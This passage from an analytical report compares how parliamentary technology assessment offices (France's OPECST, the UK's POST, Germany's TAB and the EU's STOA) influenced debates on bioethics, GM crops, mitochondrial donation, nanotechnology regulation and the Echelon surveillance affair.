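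Parliament did not pass a general law on modified organisms until May 2008. By then France was years late in applying a 2001 European directive, and the EU's court had ruled against it for the delay. The government had just banned the only modified crop that French farmers still grew. The Assembly rejected the bill by one vote, then passed it a week later. The law made growers liable for economic losses when their modified crops contaminate a neighbour's harvest. It also created a High Council for Biotechnologies, with one committee for science and another for economic, ethical and social questions.

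The liability rule and the council's two committees resemble what the panel had requested, and the council's design is closer to the panel's idea than to Le Déaut's. But ten years of court cases, field protests and public debates separated the conference from the law, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the conference influenced it.

### Why the office had a place in one field and not the other

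Bioethics and modified crops both divided the country, and legislators wrote OPECST's reports on both. The main difference was that Parliament had a decision to make on bioethics but not on crops. Each bioethics law required Parliament to review it and gave OPECST the preparatory work, and a bill eventually followed each of the first three reviews. Le Déaut's 1998 report on modified crops had no such bill to inform. Ministers and the European institutions decided which crops to approve, and the French government had announced its main decision months before the panel met.

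Concern for independence weakened the connection further. OPECST agreed to run the conference only if the government stayed out of it. The government treated the result as a matter for Parliament and never replied directly to the panel's recommendations.

This history only partly supports the idea that legislators who write reports carry their own proposals into law. Claeys worked on the same problem from the 1999 review to the inquiry before the 2004 law, which a hired expert could hardly have done. Le Déaut had at least as much standing in the office, but he had no bill to amend in 1998. Jean-François Eliaou, the deputy who co-wrote the 2018 review, also helped lead the Assembly's inquiry into bioethics, yet Parliament still decided against the review's position on unexpected genetic findings. Legislators can argue for their reports' proposals in Parliament, but they still need a relevant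 bill and a majority that agrees with them.

Critics object that such authors cannot be independent. Delvenne argues that nobody should read OPECST's recommendations as neutral scientific analysis, because politicians commission the reports, write them and then use them. The office provides some protection against bias by often pairing authors from opposing parties and publishing their hearings. Co-authors can also disagree in public, as they did in 2018, when Eliaou opposed genetic tests on people who had died without consenting to them and Senator Annie Delmont-Koropoulis supported them for the sake of relatives. Unanimous votes are less reassuring, because members agree more easily on a report that leaves the hardest question open, as the 1999 review did with embryo research.

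Delvenne also quotes an earlier study by Joly and colleagues, who observed that a few deputies specialize in subjects like modified crops and the rest leave the matter to them. If so, the office may make the members who write its reports much better informed without doing the same for the others who vote.

The charge that OPECST is closed to the public is stronger. Hardly any members of parliament attended the 1998 conference, and some in the office disliked a procedure that bypassed elected representatives. OPECST never held another such conference. In bioethics, the national ethics committee now organises the public debate. Since the 2011 law, it has had to do so before any reform, and at least every five years if none is planned. The 2026 debates included a panel of thirty citizens. The committee must present its report on the debates to OPECST, which evaluates it and explains the science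 behind the proposed reform. During the previous round, OPECST complained that the committee had consulted it only through informal contacts with its president and first vice-president.

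## The United Kingdom: mitochondrial donation and the briefing that makes no recommendation

In France, members of parliament write OPECST's reports and can argue for them before a vote. POST's briefings are written by officials, who have no vote and make no recommendations so that all sides can use their work. Their main product is the POSTnote, a four-page briefing. The board used to approve the subjects, but the officials and the head of the office now choose them, sometimes after consulting the board. They look at upcoming parliamentary business, members' questions and new research. *Social science research in Parliament* (Kenny, 2018) described the method as a literature review and interviews. Outside experts then review the draft.

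In February 2015 both Houses voted on mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that divided members on ethics and on some of the facts. Members had a POSTnote on the treatment and a great deal of other advice.

### What Parliament had to decide

Mitochondria turn sugars and fats into energy for the cell. They carry 37 genes, compared with more than 20,000 in the cell's nucleus, and a child inherits these genes only from the mother. A woman with faulty mitochondrial genes can therefore pass on a disease that damages the brain, heart or muscles and has no effective treatment. The POSTnote *Preventing Mitochondrial Disease* (2013) estimated that at least 3,500 women in the UK had potentially harmful mutations.

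Some of these women can have their embryos tested and choose the one with the fewest faulty mitochondria, but this is unlikely to help a woman whose mitochondria are mostly faulty. Mitochondrial donation uses a second woman's egg. In one technique, maternal spindle transfer, an embryologist removes the chromosomes from the donor's egg, replaces them with the mother's, and fertilises the egg. In the other, pronuclear transfer, the embryologist fertilises both eggs first and moves the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's embryo. Either way, the child has the parents' nuclear DNA and the donor's mitochondria, and a daughter would pass those mitochondria on to her children.

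The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibited clinics from implanting an egg or embryo with altered DNA. In 2008 Parliament amended the Act so that ministers could make regulations allowing an exception, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* explains that both Houses had to approve the regulations. Members vote for or against such regulations as a whole and cannot amend them, so a briefing can't influence the wording the way a French bioethics review sometimes could.

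### Four years of advice

The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), provided most of the scientific advice. The table is based mainly on POST's note and the Commons debate of 3 February 2015, as republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2015).

| Date | Source | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | HFEA expert panel | No evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but more research needed |
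| 2012 | Nuffield Council on Bioethics | Ethical for families to use the techniques if they proved acceptably safe and effective |
| 2012–13 | HFEA public consultation | General public support, provided the treatment was safe enough and regulated |
| March 2013 | HFEA expert panel | Second review, with the same overall finding |
| March 2013 | POST | First version of its note |
| June 2014 | HFEA expert panel | Third review, again with no evidence of danger, but with a list of further experiments |
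| October 2014 | POST | Updated note, including the third review |
| October 2014 | Commons Science and Technology Committee | Evidence session, then a letter telling the minister that Parliament knew enough to decide |
| January 2015 | Scientists and ethicists | Letter to The Times urging approval |
| 2 February 2015 | HFEA, through the chief medical officer | Briefing note to all members on what the outstanding experiments meant |

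The House of Commons Library, which answers members' research questions, also had a briefing, *Mitochondrial Donation*, which summarised the science, the HFEA's work and the Nuffield Council's ethical review. Its listed author, Peter Border, was also the contact for POST's note, so the two briefings were probably not independent.

Much of the remaining advice came from people who wanted the treatment. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* recorded that in 2012 patient groups and research funders were already pressing for a vote. The Academy of Medical Sciences answered the HFEA's consultation, helped to stage a public debate and joined a briefing in support of the regulations, according to its *Treatments to avoid transmission of mitochondrial disease*. On the night before the Commons vote, hundreds of people attended a meeting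 in Parliament where members heard from affected families and from both sides. Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, organised a debate there that evening, according to the Science Museum's *A remarkable moment for science*.

Supporters were prominent in the committee's evidence too. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) lists written submissions from the HFEA, a patients' charity and two research funders. The witnesses included Doug Turnbull, who led the Newcastle University team developing the treatment. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposed the change, complained in *What Good is a Scientific Meeting If You Dismiss the Science?* that many in Parliament were enthusiastic despite mounting evidence of risk to the children.

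Opponents in Parliament also made technical arguments. On 1 September 2014 the Conservative MP Fiona Bruce moved a motion that cited the HFEA's latest review and the fertility scientist Lord Winston in support of doing more research first (Parallel Parliament, 2014). In the 2015 debate, the Labour MP Robert Flello described a Chinese experiment from more than a decade earlier in which a woman had conceived triplets and none had survived. Jane Ellison, the health minister, replied that the HFEA's panel had considered the experiment. POST's note does not mention it, so Flello must have learned of it elsewhere.

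The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 17 December 2014. The Commons approved them on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament, *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation*, 2015). In the Lords, Lord Deben proposed that a joint committee of both Houses should examine the subject first (Parallel Parliament, 2015). Peers rejected his amendment on 24 February by 280 votes to 48, which cleared the regulations. Clinicians had told POST to expect tens of treatments a year rather than hundreds. Wellcome, one of the funders, has since reported the birth of eight healthy babies.

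### What POST's note could have changed

Admirers of the process have cited the vote as an example of scientific advice at work in Parliament. POST's contribution is hard to establish, because most of its note summarises other people's reviews. In 2015, for instance, members argued about an experiment that the HFEA's panel had called "critical". POST's note quotes the panel's use of the word, so a member who used it could have found it there, in the panel's own review, in the HFEA's later briefing or in a newspaper.

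Ellison listed the reviews, consultations, parliamentary debates and more than 200 parliamentary questions that had preceded the vote, but did not mention POST. Her omission is only weak evidence against POST's influence, because she was defending the government's preparations, which did not include a briefing by Parliament's own staff.

POST's particular contribution was to put the arguments of both sides in one short text. In the dispute over the words "genetic modification", for example, the text offered support for both positions. Ellison denied that the treatment was genetic modification, using a working definition that covered only changes to nuclear DNA. The Conservative MP Steve Baker objected that the treatment did modify the germ line, the DNA that people hand on to their descendants, because the change would pass to later generations. POST had told members that the change was heritable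 and essentially irreversible, but also that the scientific consensus against altering the germ line had developed around nuclear DNA, and that it was unclear whether replacing mitochondria would breach it.

Herbrand, a sociologist who studied the British debates of 2012 to 2015, argues that an analysis of what those debates left unknown has to cover more than safety. POST's note did raise some of the social questions, such as whether a child should be able to identify the donor. It also warned that the treatment would increase demand for donated eggs, which fertility clinics were already short of.

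A briefing without recommendations can still favour one side. Opponents of mitochondrial donation feared that approving it would make later changes to nuclear DNA harder to resist. POST reported this fear in a few lines, then gave three reasons why approval might have little such effect, without including a reply from the opponents. The reasons were respectable, and one came from the Nuffield Council, but the passage would probably have left a reader less worried.

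There is also some evidence that not every member read the note or remembered it. POST had explained the difference between nuclear and mitochondrial DNA on the note's first page in March 2013. Nearly two years later, the Liberal Democrat MP Julian Huppert interrupted the Commons debate because he thought members were confusing the two. Some may have known the difference and preferred the more alarming description. Others had perhaps not read the note, although POST has told EPTA that its notes often go into the "debate packs" that members receive before a debate.

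The note probably did not decide the vote. At least 128 of the members who voted for the regulations would have had to vote against them to defeat them in the Commons. In Progress Educational Trust's *Myth replacement therapy*, a research scientist described an earlier debate as fairly evenly split. But sceptical backbenchers had called that debate, and the members who attended were probably not typical of the House, so the larger majority in 2015 does not show that advice had changed many minds. At most, one can reasonably credit POST with helping some members follow an argument about evidence that other bodies had produced.

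### What members and staff say they use

*The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) examined how people in Parliament find and use research of every kind, not only POST's. University College London and POST ran the project together from 2013. The researchers surveyed 125 people and interviewed 62, of whom 30 had also answered the survey. The 157 participants were 36 MPs, 16 peers, 35 people who worked for MPs and 70 parliamentary officials. The researchers also followed two select committees and two bills, and attended some meetings that are normally closed to outsiders.

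When asked which sources they used most regularly, 5 of 23 MPs chose POST and 18 chose the Commons Library. Among MPs' staff, 4 of 32 chose POST, as did 7 of 52 officials. POST's own 2009 survey showed higher use, but it measured whether people had used more than one POSTnote in the past year. A member who read three POSTnotes a year would have counted as a user in that survey but might not call POST a regular source.

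The sample was only 23 MPs, and even if the researchers had drawn them at random, the true share could lie anywhere between about 10 and 42 per cent. The two committees and two bills dealt with local government, the built environment, small business and national insurance, so POST had little chance to show its worth on a scientific subject. On the other hand, one official on a Lords committee admitted to knowing "virtually nothing about POST". Some of the researchers also worked for POST, or had done so, and had no obvious reason to make it look little used.

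The study is more informative about what makes advice usable. When 88 people ranked their reasons for reading a piece of research, the credibility of the source came first overall and relevance second. Officials ranked the soundness of the methods third, while MPs ranked it tenth and the credibility of the source third. MPs therefore gave more weight to who had produced the research than to how it was produced. This is a practical argument for POST's refusal to make recommendations, because sound methods might not be enough to win back MPs who had come to see it as partisan.

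Lack of time was the other main constraint. None of the 11 MPs who answered the question agreed that they had enough time to find and use research. Participants wanted short, clear texts with a summary at the top, and several praised POSTnotes for providing this. They also said that research had most effect at the start of a committee's inquiry, before its members had settled on their questions. By the time a committee took evidence on a bill, the government and opposition had often fixed their positions. POST published its first note on mitochondrial donation almost two years before the vote, early enough to be useful.

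Good timing and presentation do not guarantee that research will change anyone's mind. Ten participants described using research to support a view, usually one already held. One MP observed that some members oppose bills on moral or ethical grounds, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that such members may not need research on subjects like stem cells and abortion. Mitochondrial donation is a similar subject. Someone who believed that nobody should alter an embryo's DNA had no reason to reconsider after reading that the expert panel had found no evidence of danger.

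Advice also reaches members through other people. Of the 47 officials who answered a question about where they got their research, 39 mostly looked for it themselves, while 11 of 18 MPs were mostly sent theirs without asking. *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research*, a study of Parliament's own research staff, found that they liked to get academic work through an intermediary such as POST because this gave them some assurance of its quality. A member may therefore rely on POST's work in a Library briefing or a speech drafted by an assistant without knowing where it came from, and surveys that ask members about POST by name won't capture this use.

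The usual question of whether Parliament would have acted differently without a particular office can also mislead when several sources overlap. If either POST or the Library had published nothing on mitochondrial donation, members could have used the other's briefing, and both Houses would almost certainly still have approved the regulations. Neither briefing mattered by that standard, but if both had been missing, members would have depended much more on the government, the regulator and campaigners, all of whom had a position to defend. The HFEA's panels were harder to replace, because POST and the Library were both summarising their work.

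## Nanotechnology in the Bundestag and the European Parliament

When the Bundestag publishes a report by its assessment office, TAB, as an official paper, its committees have to deal with it, whereas British MPs are free to ignore a POSTnote. TAB's 2003 study of nanotechnology went through this procedure. The European Parliament's panel, STOA, studied nanotechnology a few years later, but no committee had to respond to its work.

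### Why chemicals law fitted nanomaterials badly

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Nanomaterials have structures smaller than 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, and at that size a substance can behave differently than it does in larger pieces. One reason is that quantum effects become more important. Another is that smaller pieces have more surface area for the same volume, and many chemical reactions take place at surfaces. Cutting a cube one centimetre wide into cubes ten nanometres wide would multiply the total surface area by a million, from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres. By the early 2000s manufacturers were already using nanoparticles in car tyres, catalysts and sunscreens.

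European chemicals law took little account of particle size, as the German federal government explained in a report to the Bundestag (Bundesregierung 2007). REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, regulated substances by their composition, regardless of the size and shape of their particles. Companies did not have to notify a nanoscale version of a substance separately if the coarser version was already registered. The official specifications for food additives did not mention particle size either. In principle, safety data on a coarse powder could therefore also be used for particles small enough to pass through cell membranes. Makers of food and cosmetics also did not have to tell customers that their products contained nanoparticles.

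Legislators could not easily close this gap because they had no internationally recognised definition of a nanomaterial to write into law. Inspectors also lacked agreed methods for detecting the particles and testing whether they were harmful.

### How a TAB report moves through the Bundestag

According to Ganzevles and van Est, TAB's procedure came out of a political compromise in 1989. The Social Democrats wanted a commission of members with its own scientific unit, and the Greens wanted an academy that would host public debate. Each plan involved 40 to 50 researchers. Employers' representatives feared a large bureaucracy that would slow down innovation, while the Greens feared an office that would only win public acceptance for new technology. The Christian Democrats proposed a small unit, run by an outside institute and supervised by the Bundestag's research committee, and the majority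 voted for it. When the Social Democrats and Greens gained a majority in 1998, they kept the arrangement.

Rule 56a of the Bundestag's rules of procedure makes the research committee responsible for commissioning technology assessments and evaluating them for the whole parliament. The committee sets its own principles for doing so.

A study begins with a request from a committee or a party group. TAB's scientists check whether each request is relevant and feasible, and whether other researchers are already working on it. They then combine overlapping requests. In the 2010 round, they fitted more than 30 of the members' questions into 13 topics and had to leave out about half of all the questions. The selection took three to four months.

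The research committee has a group of rapporteurs for technology assessment, one from each party group, who prepare all its decisions about TAB. They have committed to deciding by consensus, although the Bundestag normally decides by majority. Each party can therefore block a study that it thinks its opponents want to use against it, and a party that has agreed to a study will find it harder to dismiss the result as partisan. Ganzevles and van Est acknowledge that the rule may also keep TAB from studying the most contentious subjects. TAB's work may therefore be generally well received partly because it covers topics that all the parties were willing to have studied.

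TAB had eight scientists in Berlin around 2012, too few to cover every field, so it proposes outside experts and institutes to the committee and pays them to write reports on particular questions. About €613,000 of its annual budget of roughly €2 million was available for these reports. While a study is in progress, TAB also holds workshops where members of parliament meet scientists and often interest groups. TAB's director alone is responsible for the scientific accuracy of the final text.

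After the research committee approves a report, the Bundestag usually publishes it as a *Drucksache*, an official parliamentary paper. The council of elders, which manages the Bundestag's business, decides which other committees should give an opinion. Those committees must put the report on their agendas and reply to the research committee, which then sends the report to the plenary with a recommendation.

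This compulsory referral guarantees a report a place on the agenda, but members may still not be interested in it. A committee may only take note of the report, and the party groups may only make formal statements in the plenary. TAB reports mostly give background and options, so the Bundestag usually responds mildly, for example by asking the government to bear the findings in mind.

### The 2003 report and the motions that followed

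All the party groups on the research committee suggested the nanotechnology study, according to *Nanotechnologie* (2009), TAB's article on what became of it. The article calls the study the first comprehensive one on the subject in the world, but members of the Bundestag described it in 2004 as the first in Germany.

*Nanotechnology* (Paschen, Coenen and colleagues, 2003) examined six industries in detail, including cars and textiles, as well as computing and the life sciences. It found German research in a strong position. Only the United States and Japan published more on nanotechnology, and only the United States applied for more patents. Germany spent about €200 million of public money on the field in 2002, more than half of all public funding for nanotechnology in the EU.

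Their findings on risk were much less certain. Concern about inhaling nanoparticles rested mainly on analogies with ultrafine particles, which other researchers had studied for longer. Nanotubes, extremely thin hollow fibres, might harm the lungs as asbestos does. Consumers already took in nanoparticles through food and cosmetics, yet scientists knew almost nothing about how manufactured particles spread through the environment or affected it over many years.

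Paschen and colleagues also examined the more extreme predictions, including "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might destroy all life on earth. They thought a critical discussion of such visions could be useful, but warned that it might divert money and attention from the more pressing question of how real nanoparticles affect health. They were just as wary of promoting nanotechnology with grand promises, which could disappoint people or encourage equally grand fears.

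According to TAB's later article, the report called for much more research on health and environmental effects, better public information, more interdisciplinary training and a systematic review of the law. The research committee accepted the report in autumn 2003 at a public event in the Bundestag. It appeared as an official paper, the Deutscher Bundestag's *TA-Projekt* (2004), on 15 March 2004.

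TAB states that all the party groups then tabled motions that referred to its results. It lists four documents as motions, but one of them is the published report. In the motion from the governing Social Democrats and Greens, dated 5 May 2004, Burchardt, Tauss and colleagues (2004) repeated TAB's three-part definition of nanotechnology almost word for word, summarised its findings on Germany's position and on risk, and cited the report as a reason to act. They asked the government to study how nanoparticles spread and what they do to living things, to start a discussion on arms control, and to find out whether the law needed to change. They also wanted 5 per cent of federal research money for nanotechnology to go to ecological, ethical, social and health questions.

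Accounts of what happened to this motion conflict. TAB wrote in 2009 that none of the motions had come to a vote. The Greens, in questions reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Potenziale und Risiken der Nanotechnologie* (2006), stated that the Bundestag had adopted their motion in May 2004. The cover note to the government's 2007 report on the law refers to a Bundestag decision of 16 December 2004. Most probably members tabled the motion in May and adopted it, perhaps with changes, in December, which would mean that TAB understated its own success.

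### More effect on research than on the law

The research ministry started several programmes in the following years. A 2006 action plan brought together the government's work on nanotechnology. From 2007, companies, scientists, ministries and campaign groups took part in a "NanoDialog", which produced guidance on handling nanomaterials responsibly. Projects such as NanoCare studied safety. TAB maintains that the programmes launched since 2005 clearly followed the needs its report had identified.

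Members said much the same in a plenary debate on 26 April 2007, which TAB quotes. Ulla Burchardt, the Social Democrat who chaired the research committee, told the Bundestag that the motion had taken up TAB's recommendations "in all parts". Cornelia Pieper, a Free Democrat and the committee's vice-chair, said something similar. The Christian Democrat Johann-Henrich Krummacher listed the programmes with which the Bundestag and the government had responded to TAB's advice. Members of three parties rarely credit a report so openly. But Burchardt was partly praising her own work, since she had led the 2004 motion and her committee supervised TAB.

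TAB's report cannot have caused all of the growth in research funding. The ministry's funding rose from about €35 million in 2000 to more than €88 million in 2002, before TAB had reported, and then more slowly to nearly €124 million in 2004. The ministry had also set up six centres of expertise from 1998, and it published its own nanotechnology strategy in March 2004, the same month TAB's report became an official paper.

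It is more plausible that TAB helped direct some of this money towards research on risks, though it was not the only source of the idea. The ministry had commissioned three assessments of its own, including one on nanotechnology and health, which Burchardt and colleagues cited when they asked for more research on health effects.

The sums also fell well short of what the motion had requested. TAB lists €7.6 million for safety research between 2006 and 2009, an average of €1.9 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of the ministry's project funding in 2004. The true share could be higher, because other programmes may have paid for related work. In 2006 the Greens complained that the government had met many of the motion's demands only partly or not at all.

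The effect on the law was smaller but easier to trace. TAB had called for a review of the legal framework, the motion requested one, and the government delivered it in August 2007, citing the Bundestag's decision. Most assessment offices cannot show such a well-documented link. But the review took two years and eight months, and the government concluded that existing laws did not, in principle, need to change. It called its report a snapshot and argued that agreed definitions and test methods had to come first.

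TAB's main finding on risk suited research policy better than regulation. If nobody knows what nanoparticles do in the lungs or in a river, a parliament has good reason to fund research, and members of every party can support that. The same ignorance gave the government a reason to wait before writing new rules. *Nanotechnologie*, a later Bundestag motion by the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, included the words "targeted research funding" in its subtitle.

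The Bundestag also had limited power over the rules, because REACH and much of the law on food were European law. In 2007 the EU institutions were discussing proposals to make manufacturers submit an additive for a new safety evaluation if they significantly changed how they made it, with particle size as one criterion. The Bundestag could not write such proposals, though the German government could influence them in Brussels.

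### A harder subject: the next generations of modified crops

The parties all wanted German nanotechnology to succeed, but they disagreed about genetically modified crops. TAB later studied the "second and third generation" of these crops. The first generation consisted mostly of plants that resist insects or herbicides. Breeders intended the second to have more useful contents, such as healthier oils, and the third to produce drugs or industrial materials.

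TAB was rather sceptical about the economic prospects of these plants. The research committee presented the report at a public meeting, and the response was so strong that the committee organised a second meeting with outside experts. Members and interest groups disputed the conclusions, but the German Society of Biologists said that the report made it possible to return to a "sober and factual discussion". A representative of an environmental group told Ganzevles and van Est's researchers that TAB was the only "non-biased source" on the subject.

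The federal government then quoted TAB's study at length in its third report on experience with the law on genetic engineering. The government praised the study's broad treatment as an ideal basis for discussing possible research and uses, even though TAB had doubted the prospects of a technology with strong commercial backers.

The study had less influence than the work on nanotechnology, though. The government quoted it, but it is not known to have led to any new policy or amendment to the law. It seems to have made the debate better informed without bringing the parties closer together. The consensus rule had nevertheless allowed a study of a divisive subject, perhaps because future crops were less contentious than those already being grown.

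### The Bundestag's evaluation of 2010

In September 2010 the Bundestag's research committee published an official paper reviewing TAB's first twenty years. According to TAB, the committee concluded that the money spent on the office was "a worthwhile investment". The committee was partly evaluating itself, since it chose TAB's topics and approved its reports.

The review's examples are more useful than its verdict. TAB came closest to a bill with a 2003 report on geothermal power. Social Democrats and Greens used it to write a motion, which the Bundestag considered alongside a new renewable energy bill, and members took up central parts of TAB's analysis of possible state support. As with the French bioethics reviews, members received the advice when they had a legislative text to consider. In 2004 several members cited a TAB report on the military use of space in a plenary debate, one of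 them to argue against weapons in space. TAB also presented a study of electronic petitions to the chairs of the federal and state parliaments' petition committees, who could use it most directly.

A committee defending its office will naturally choose its best cases. The chairwoman was franker in an interview for Ganzevles and van Est's study, saying that some reports of the highest scientific quality had left no identifiable trace in parliamentary proceedings, and that TAB was not responsible for what members did with its work. Someone inside TAB agreed that there were no "impacts like an earthquake" and that a report did not simply turn into a bill.

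The committee wanted to keep the consensus rule "at all costs". It also pointed out that TAB's budget had not grown with the number of requests and was clearly too small to meet them. Requests now came from almost every committee, whereas the early ones had come from a much narrower group. However, the committee did not reach consensus on two opposition motions about TAB, and in November 2010 it recommended that the Bundestag reject them (Feist, Röspel et al., 2010).

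### STOA's study and its audience of one

European institutions took an interest in nanotechnology at about the same time as the Bundestag. The European Commission's paper on a European strategy, *Auf dem Weg zu einer europäischen Strategie für Nanotechnologie* (2004), appeared in the same month as the motion by Burchardt and colleagues. STOA's study followed in 2007.

In STOA's early years, its outside contractors were often scientific specialists with little experience of advising politicians, and the panel frequently found their reports hard to use. In October 2005 it therefore began working with a consortium of European assessment bodies. The institute that runs TAB led the group, which also included POST, the Rathenau Institute and the Danish and Flemish offices. In *TA in der Praxis*, three of the researchers involved, Fiedeler, Hennen and Schippl (2008), gave an unusually candid account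 of their first projects.

The nanotechnology project was the idea of one member of STOA's panel, who had heard from contacts in industry that nanotechnology could replace hazardous chemicals in some cases and wanted to know whether there were more. The member was also involved in the negotiations on REACH, which probably explains the interest in hazardous substances. But the study had no direct connection with that law, which mainly concerned chemicals already in use, and nobody was discussing rules for new ones at the time.

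The contractors reviewed existing and possible uses of nanotechnology. They did not examine which interest groups stood to gain or lose, which a fuller technology assessment would have done. They doubted whether it made sense to fund nanotechnology specifically as a substitute for dangerous chemicals. A firmer answer would require studying each use from production to disposal, which the contractors thought worthwhile only where there were concrete signs that nanotechnology could make a decisive difference.

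The workshop went badly. The contractors had planned a working meeting where experts would check the interim findings, but STOA's panel wanted an event that would make its work better known in the Parliament. The organisers tried to do both and added an introductory lecture for newcomers. Apart from the invited experts, ten to fifteen people came. The only member of the European Parliament among them was the one who had proposed the project. The experts, who had probably expected to address legislators, were disappointed. STOA emailed the final report to every member and published it online, but did little else to distribute it.

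A small budget was one of STOA's difficulties. It had about €500,000 a year and began ten projects in the first year, an average of about €50,000 each. TAB, which served a single national parliament, had a budget about four times as large a few years later. STOA's contractors had to rely mostly on existing literature and described the result as closer to a minimum version of technology assessment.

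Members also lacked time. For a study of alternative fuels, the contractors sent STOA a list of the people they planned to interview, as agreed, and nobody replied. Even when a subject was politically important, few members took part. In 2006 the contractors studied Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, while the Commission and a group of companies were negotiating over who would pay for it and bear the risks. The Parliament expected to have to vote on the contract, but only three members attended the workshop. All members received the contractors' briefing note, which described the disputes that later ended the negotiations, well before the failure became public.

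Fiedeler and colleagues traced much of this to STOA's position. A TAB report goes to committees that must reply, whereas a STOA report only offered information, and the Parliament's rules did not oblige any committee to discuss it. Fiedeler and colleagues were contractors, so they had an interest in blaming the Parliament's procedures rather than their own studies, but the attendance figures reflected poorly on them too. They suggested that STOA should routinely present results to the relevant committees. By 2014 STOA was contacting those committees and arranging presentations, according to TAB (2014).

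STOA's studies of electronic surveillance had gained attention in Brussels some years earlier through public controversy rather than formal referral. The nanotechnology study had neither a public controversy nor a guaranteed place on an agenda.

### The European rules of 2009

The European Parliament eventually took a firmer line than the German government. In April 2009 it adopted a resolution on nanomaterials that rejected the view that existing law dealt with them adequately. In November the EU adopted a cosmetics regulation that requires manufacturers to put the word "nano" in brackets after any nanomaterial listed as an ingredient on the label.

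| Date | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | TAB completes its report | |
| May 2004 | Social Democrats and Greens table their motion | The Commission proposes a strategy |
| December 2004 | The Bundestag takes the decision that leads to a legal review | |
| 2007 | Members praise TAB's report in April; the government finds no need for new law in August | STOA publishes its study |
| April 2009 | | Parliament adopts its resolution |
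| November 2009 | | The cosmetics regulation requires "nano" on labels |

STOA's study came early enough that it could have contributed to both measures, but its subject makes this unlikely. It examined how nanotechnology might remove dangerous substances from products. The members who wanted labels were concerned that nanoparticles might themselves be dangerous, and that buyers could not tell which products contained them. The study contained little that would have supported an amendment on sunscreen.

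The contractors' long discussion of how to define nanotechnology was the one part of their report that could have been relevant, because no labelling rule can work without a definition. But legislators could also look elsewhere for one. A working party of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had agreed a working definition by August 2007.

The amendments are more likely to have come from the Commission's scientific committees, campaign groups or the members who steered the two texts through Parliament than from STOA, because product safety was much closer to their work. This is an inference from what each group was working on, and it can't show which of them persuaded the Parliament. The case for STOA's influence is weaker still. Its study was about replacing hazardous chemicals and had one member at its workshop, so it is hard to see how it led to a warning on sunscreen.

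## The European Parliament and the Echelon surveillance network, 1998 to 2001

In 1998, two pages of a STOA study on police and surveillance technology started an argument that lasted almost five years. They described Echelon, a network that, according to the study, let the United States and four allies intercept telephone calls, faxes and emails all over the world. The study had a far larger audience than STOA's workshop on nanotechnology, which only one member of the European Parliament attended.

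### What Echelon was, and why the Parliament took an interest

The United States and Britain agreed in March 1946 to share intercepted communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined the secret pact, known as UKUSA. In 1996 the New Zealand researcher Nicky Hager published a detailed account of how the partners worked, for which he interviewed more than 50 people involved in intelligence. *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* (Schmid, 2001), which a German Social Democrat later wrote for the Parliament, summarised Hager's description. Ground stations in several parts of the world picked up the signals of commercial satellites. Computers called "dictionaries" searched the messages for keywords and addresses supplied by each partner, and analysts read what the computers selected.

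The European Parliament had no authority over any of this, because the EU's treaties left state security to the member states. But it helped make European data protection law, and it had an interest in fair competition between firms in the common market. Schmid also argued for acting at European level because a national parliament that supervises its country's spies mainly protects its own voters, which leaves people whose messages a foreign service intercepts with no law or representative to turn to.

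### Two pages in a study of police technology

STOA's investigation of Echelon grew out of a general study of "technologies of political control", which the British member Glyn Ford proposed in 1996, according to *The ECHELON Affair* (Piodi and Mombelli, 2014), a history from the Parliament's research service, which also houses STOA. STOA gave the work to the Omega Foundation in Manchester, which the journalist Giussani (1998) described as a human rights organisation. Omega's analyst, Wright, was openly critical of his subject, and his report, *An appraisal of technologies of political control* (1998), also covered crowd control and "non-lethal" weapons. According to *An Appraisal of Technologies of Political Control* in the civil liberties newsletter FECL, he built on the work of a group of British scientists who had warned in the 1970s of a "new technology of repression".

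Wright claimed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) routinely intercepted all email, telephone and fax communications in Europe. He cited Hager's book, but Hager later told the Parliament that the partners had limited resources and could not intercept everything.

According to the Omega Foundation's *An Appraisal of the Technologies of Political Control* (1998), STOA's panel saw the study on 18 December 1997 and the civil liberties committee saw it on 27 January 1998. STOA distributed it only on paper, as a working document. On 28 January, McLellan (1998) told an internet mailing list where to find extracts online, in *EuroParl Report*, and within weeks civil liberties groups had put the text on several websites. On 9 February, felipe (1998) copied the Echelon passage to another list, in *National & International Communications Interceptions Networks*, with a notice that the study was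 "not an official publication of STOA or of the European Parliament". Most people nevertheless knew it as the European Parliament's report. The campaign group Statewatch called it excellent in its *EU surveillance report* (1998). When an updated version appeared that September, the Dutch newspaper journalist Klaver (1998) got her copy from the Omega Foundation, according to her *2nd Report on Political Control Technologies*.

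The STOA study's connection with the Parliament probably mattered more than its evidence, which was not new. A Swedish member, Jonas Sjöstedt, asked the Council, which represents the national governments, about Echelon in May 1997 and received no answer on that point. After the study, members put more than a dozen questions to the Council and the European Commission. The Council replied that it had no information. The Commission said it could act only on official information, not on press reports or studies. In September 1998 the Parliament passed a cautious resolution that recognised the "vital role" of electronic surveillance against terrorists and drug traffickers, but asked for democratic control, a code of conduct and better encryption.

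### The follow-up studies of 1999

The civil liberties committee asked STOA for further work, and STOA commissioned a five-part project on surveillance and the theft of economic information. Nikos Bogonikolos surveyed experts for one part, and Franck Leprévost wrote another on encryption. The survey, in the European Parliament's *Development of surveillance technology and risk of abuse of economic information*, restated Wright's claim that Echelon intercepted all messages in Europe.

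The British journalist Campbell (1999) wrote the most influential part, which described in technical detail how an agency could tap each kind of communication. His most damaging allegation was that the United States had turned a Cold War system against European companies. In the mid-1990s, for example, the NSA reportedly intercepted faxes and calls between the aircraft maker Airbus and Saudi Arabia's national airline. The interception exposed bribes, and an American competitor won the $6 billion contract. Campbell's evidence for such cases came from American newspapers.

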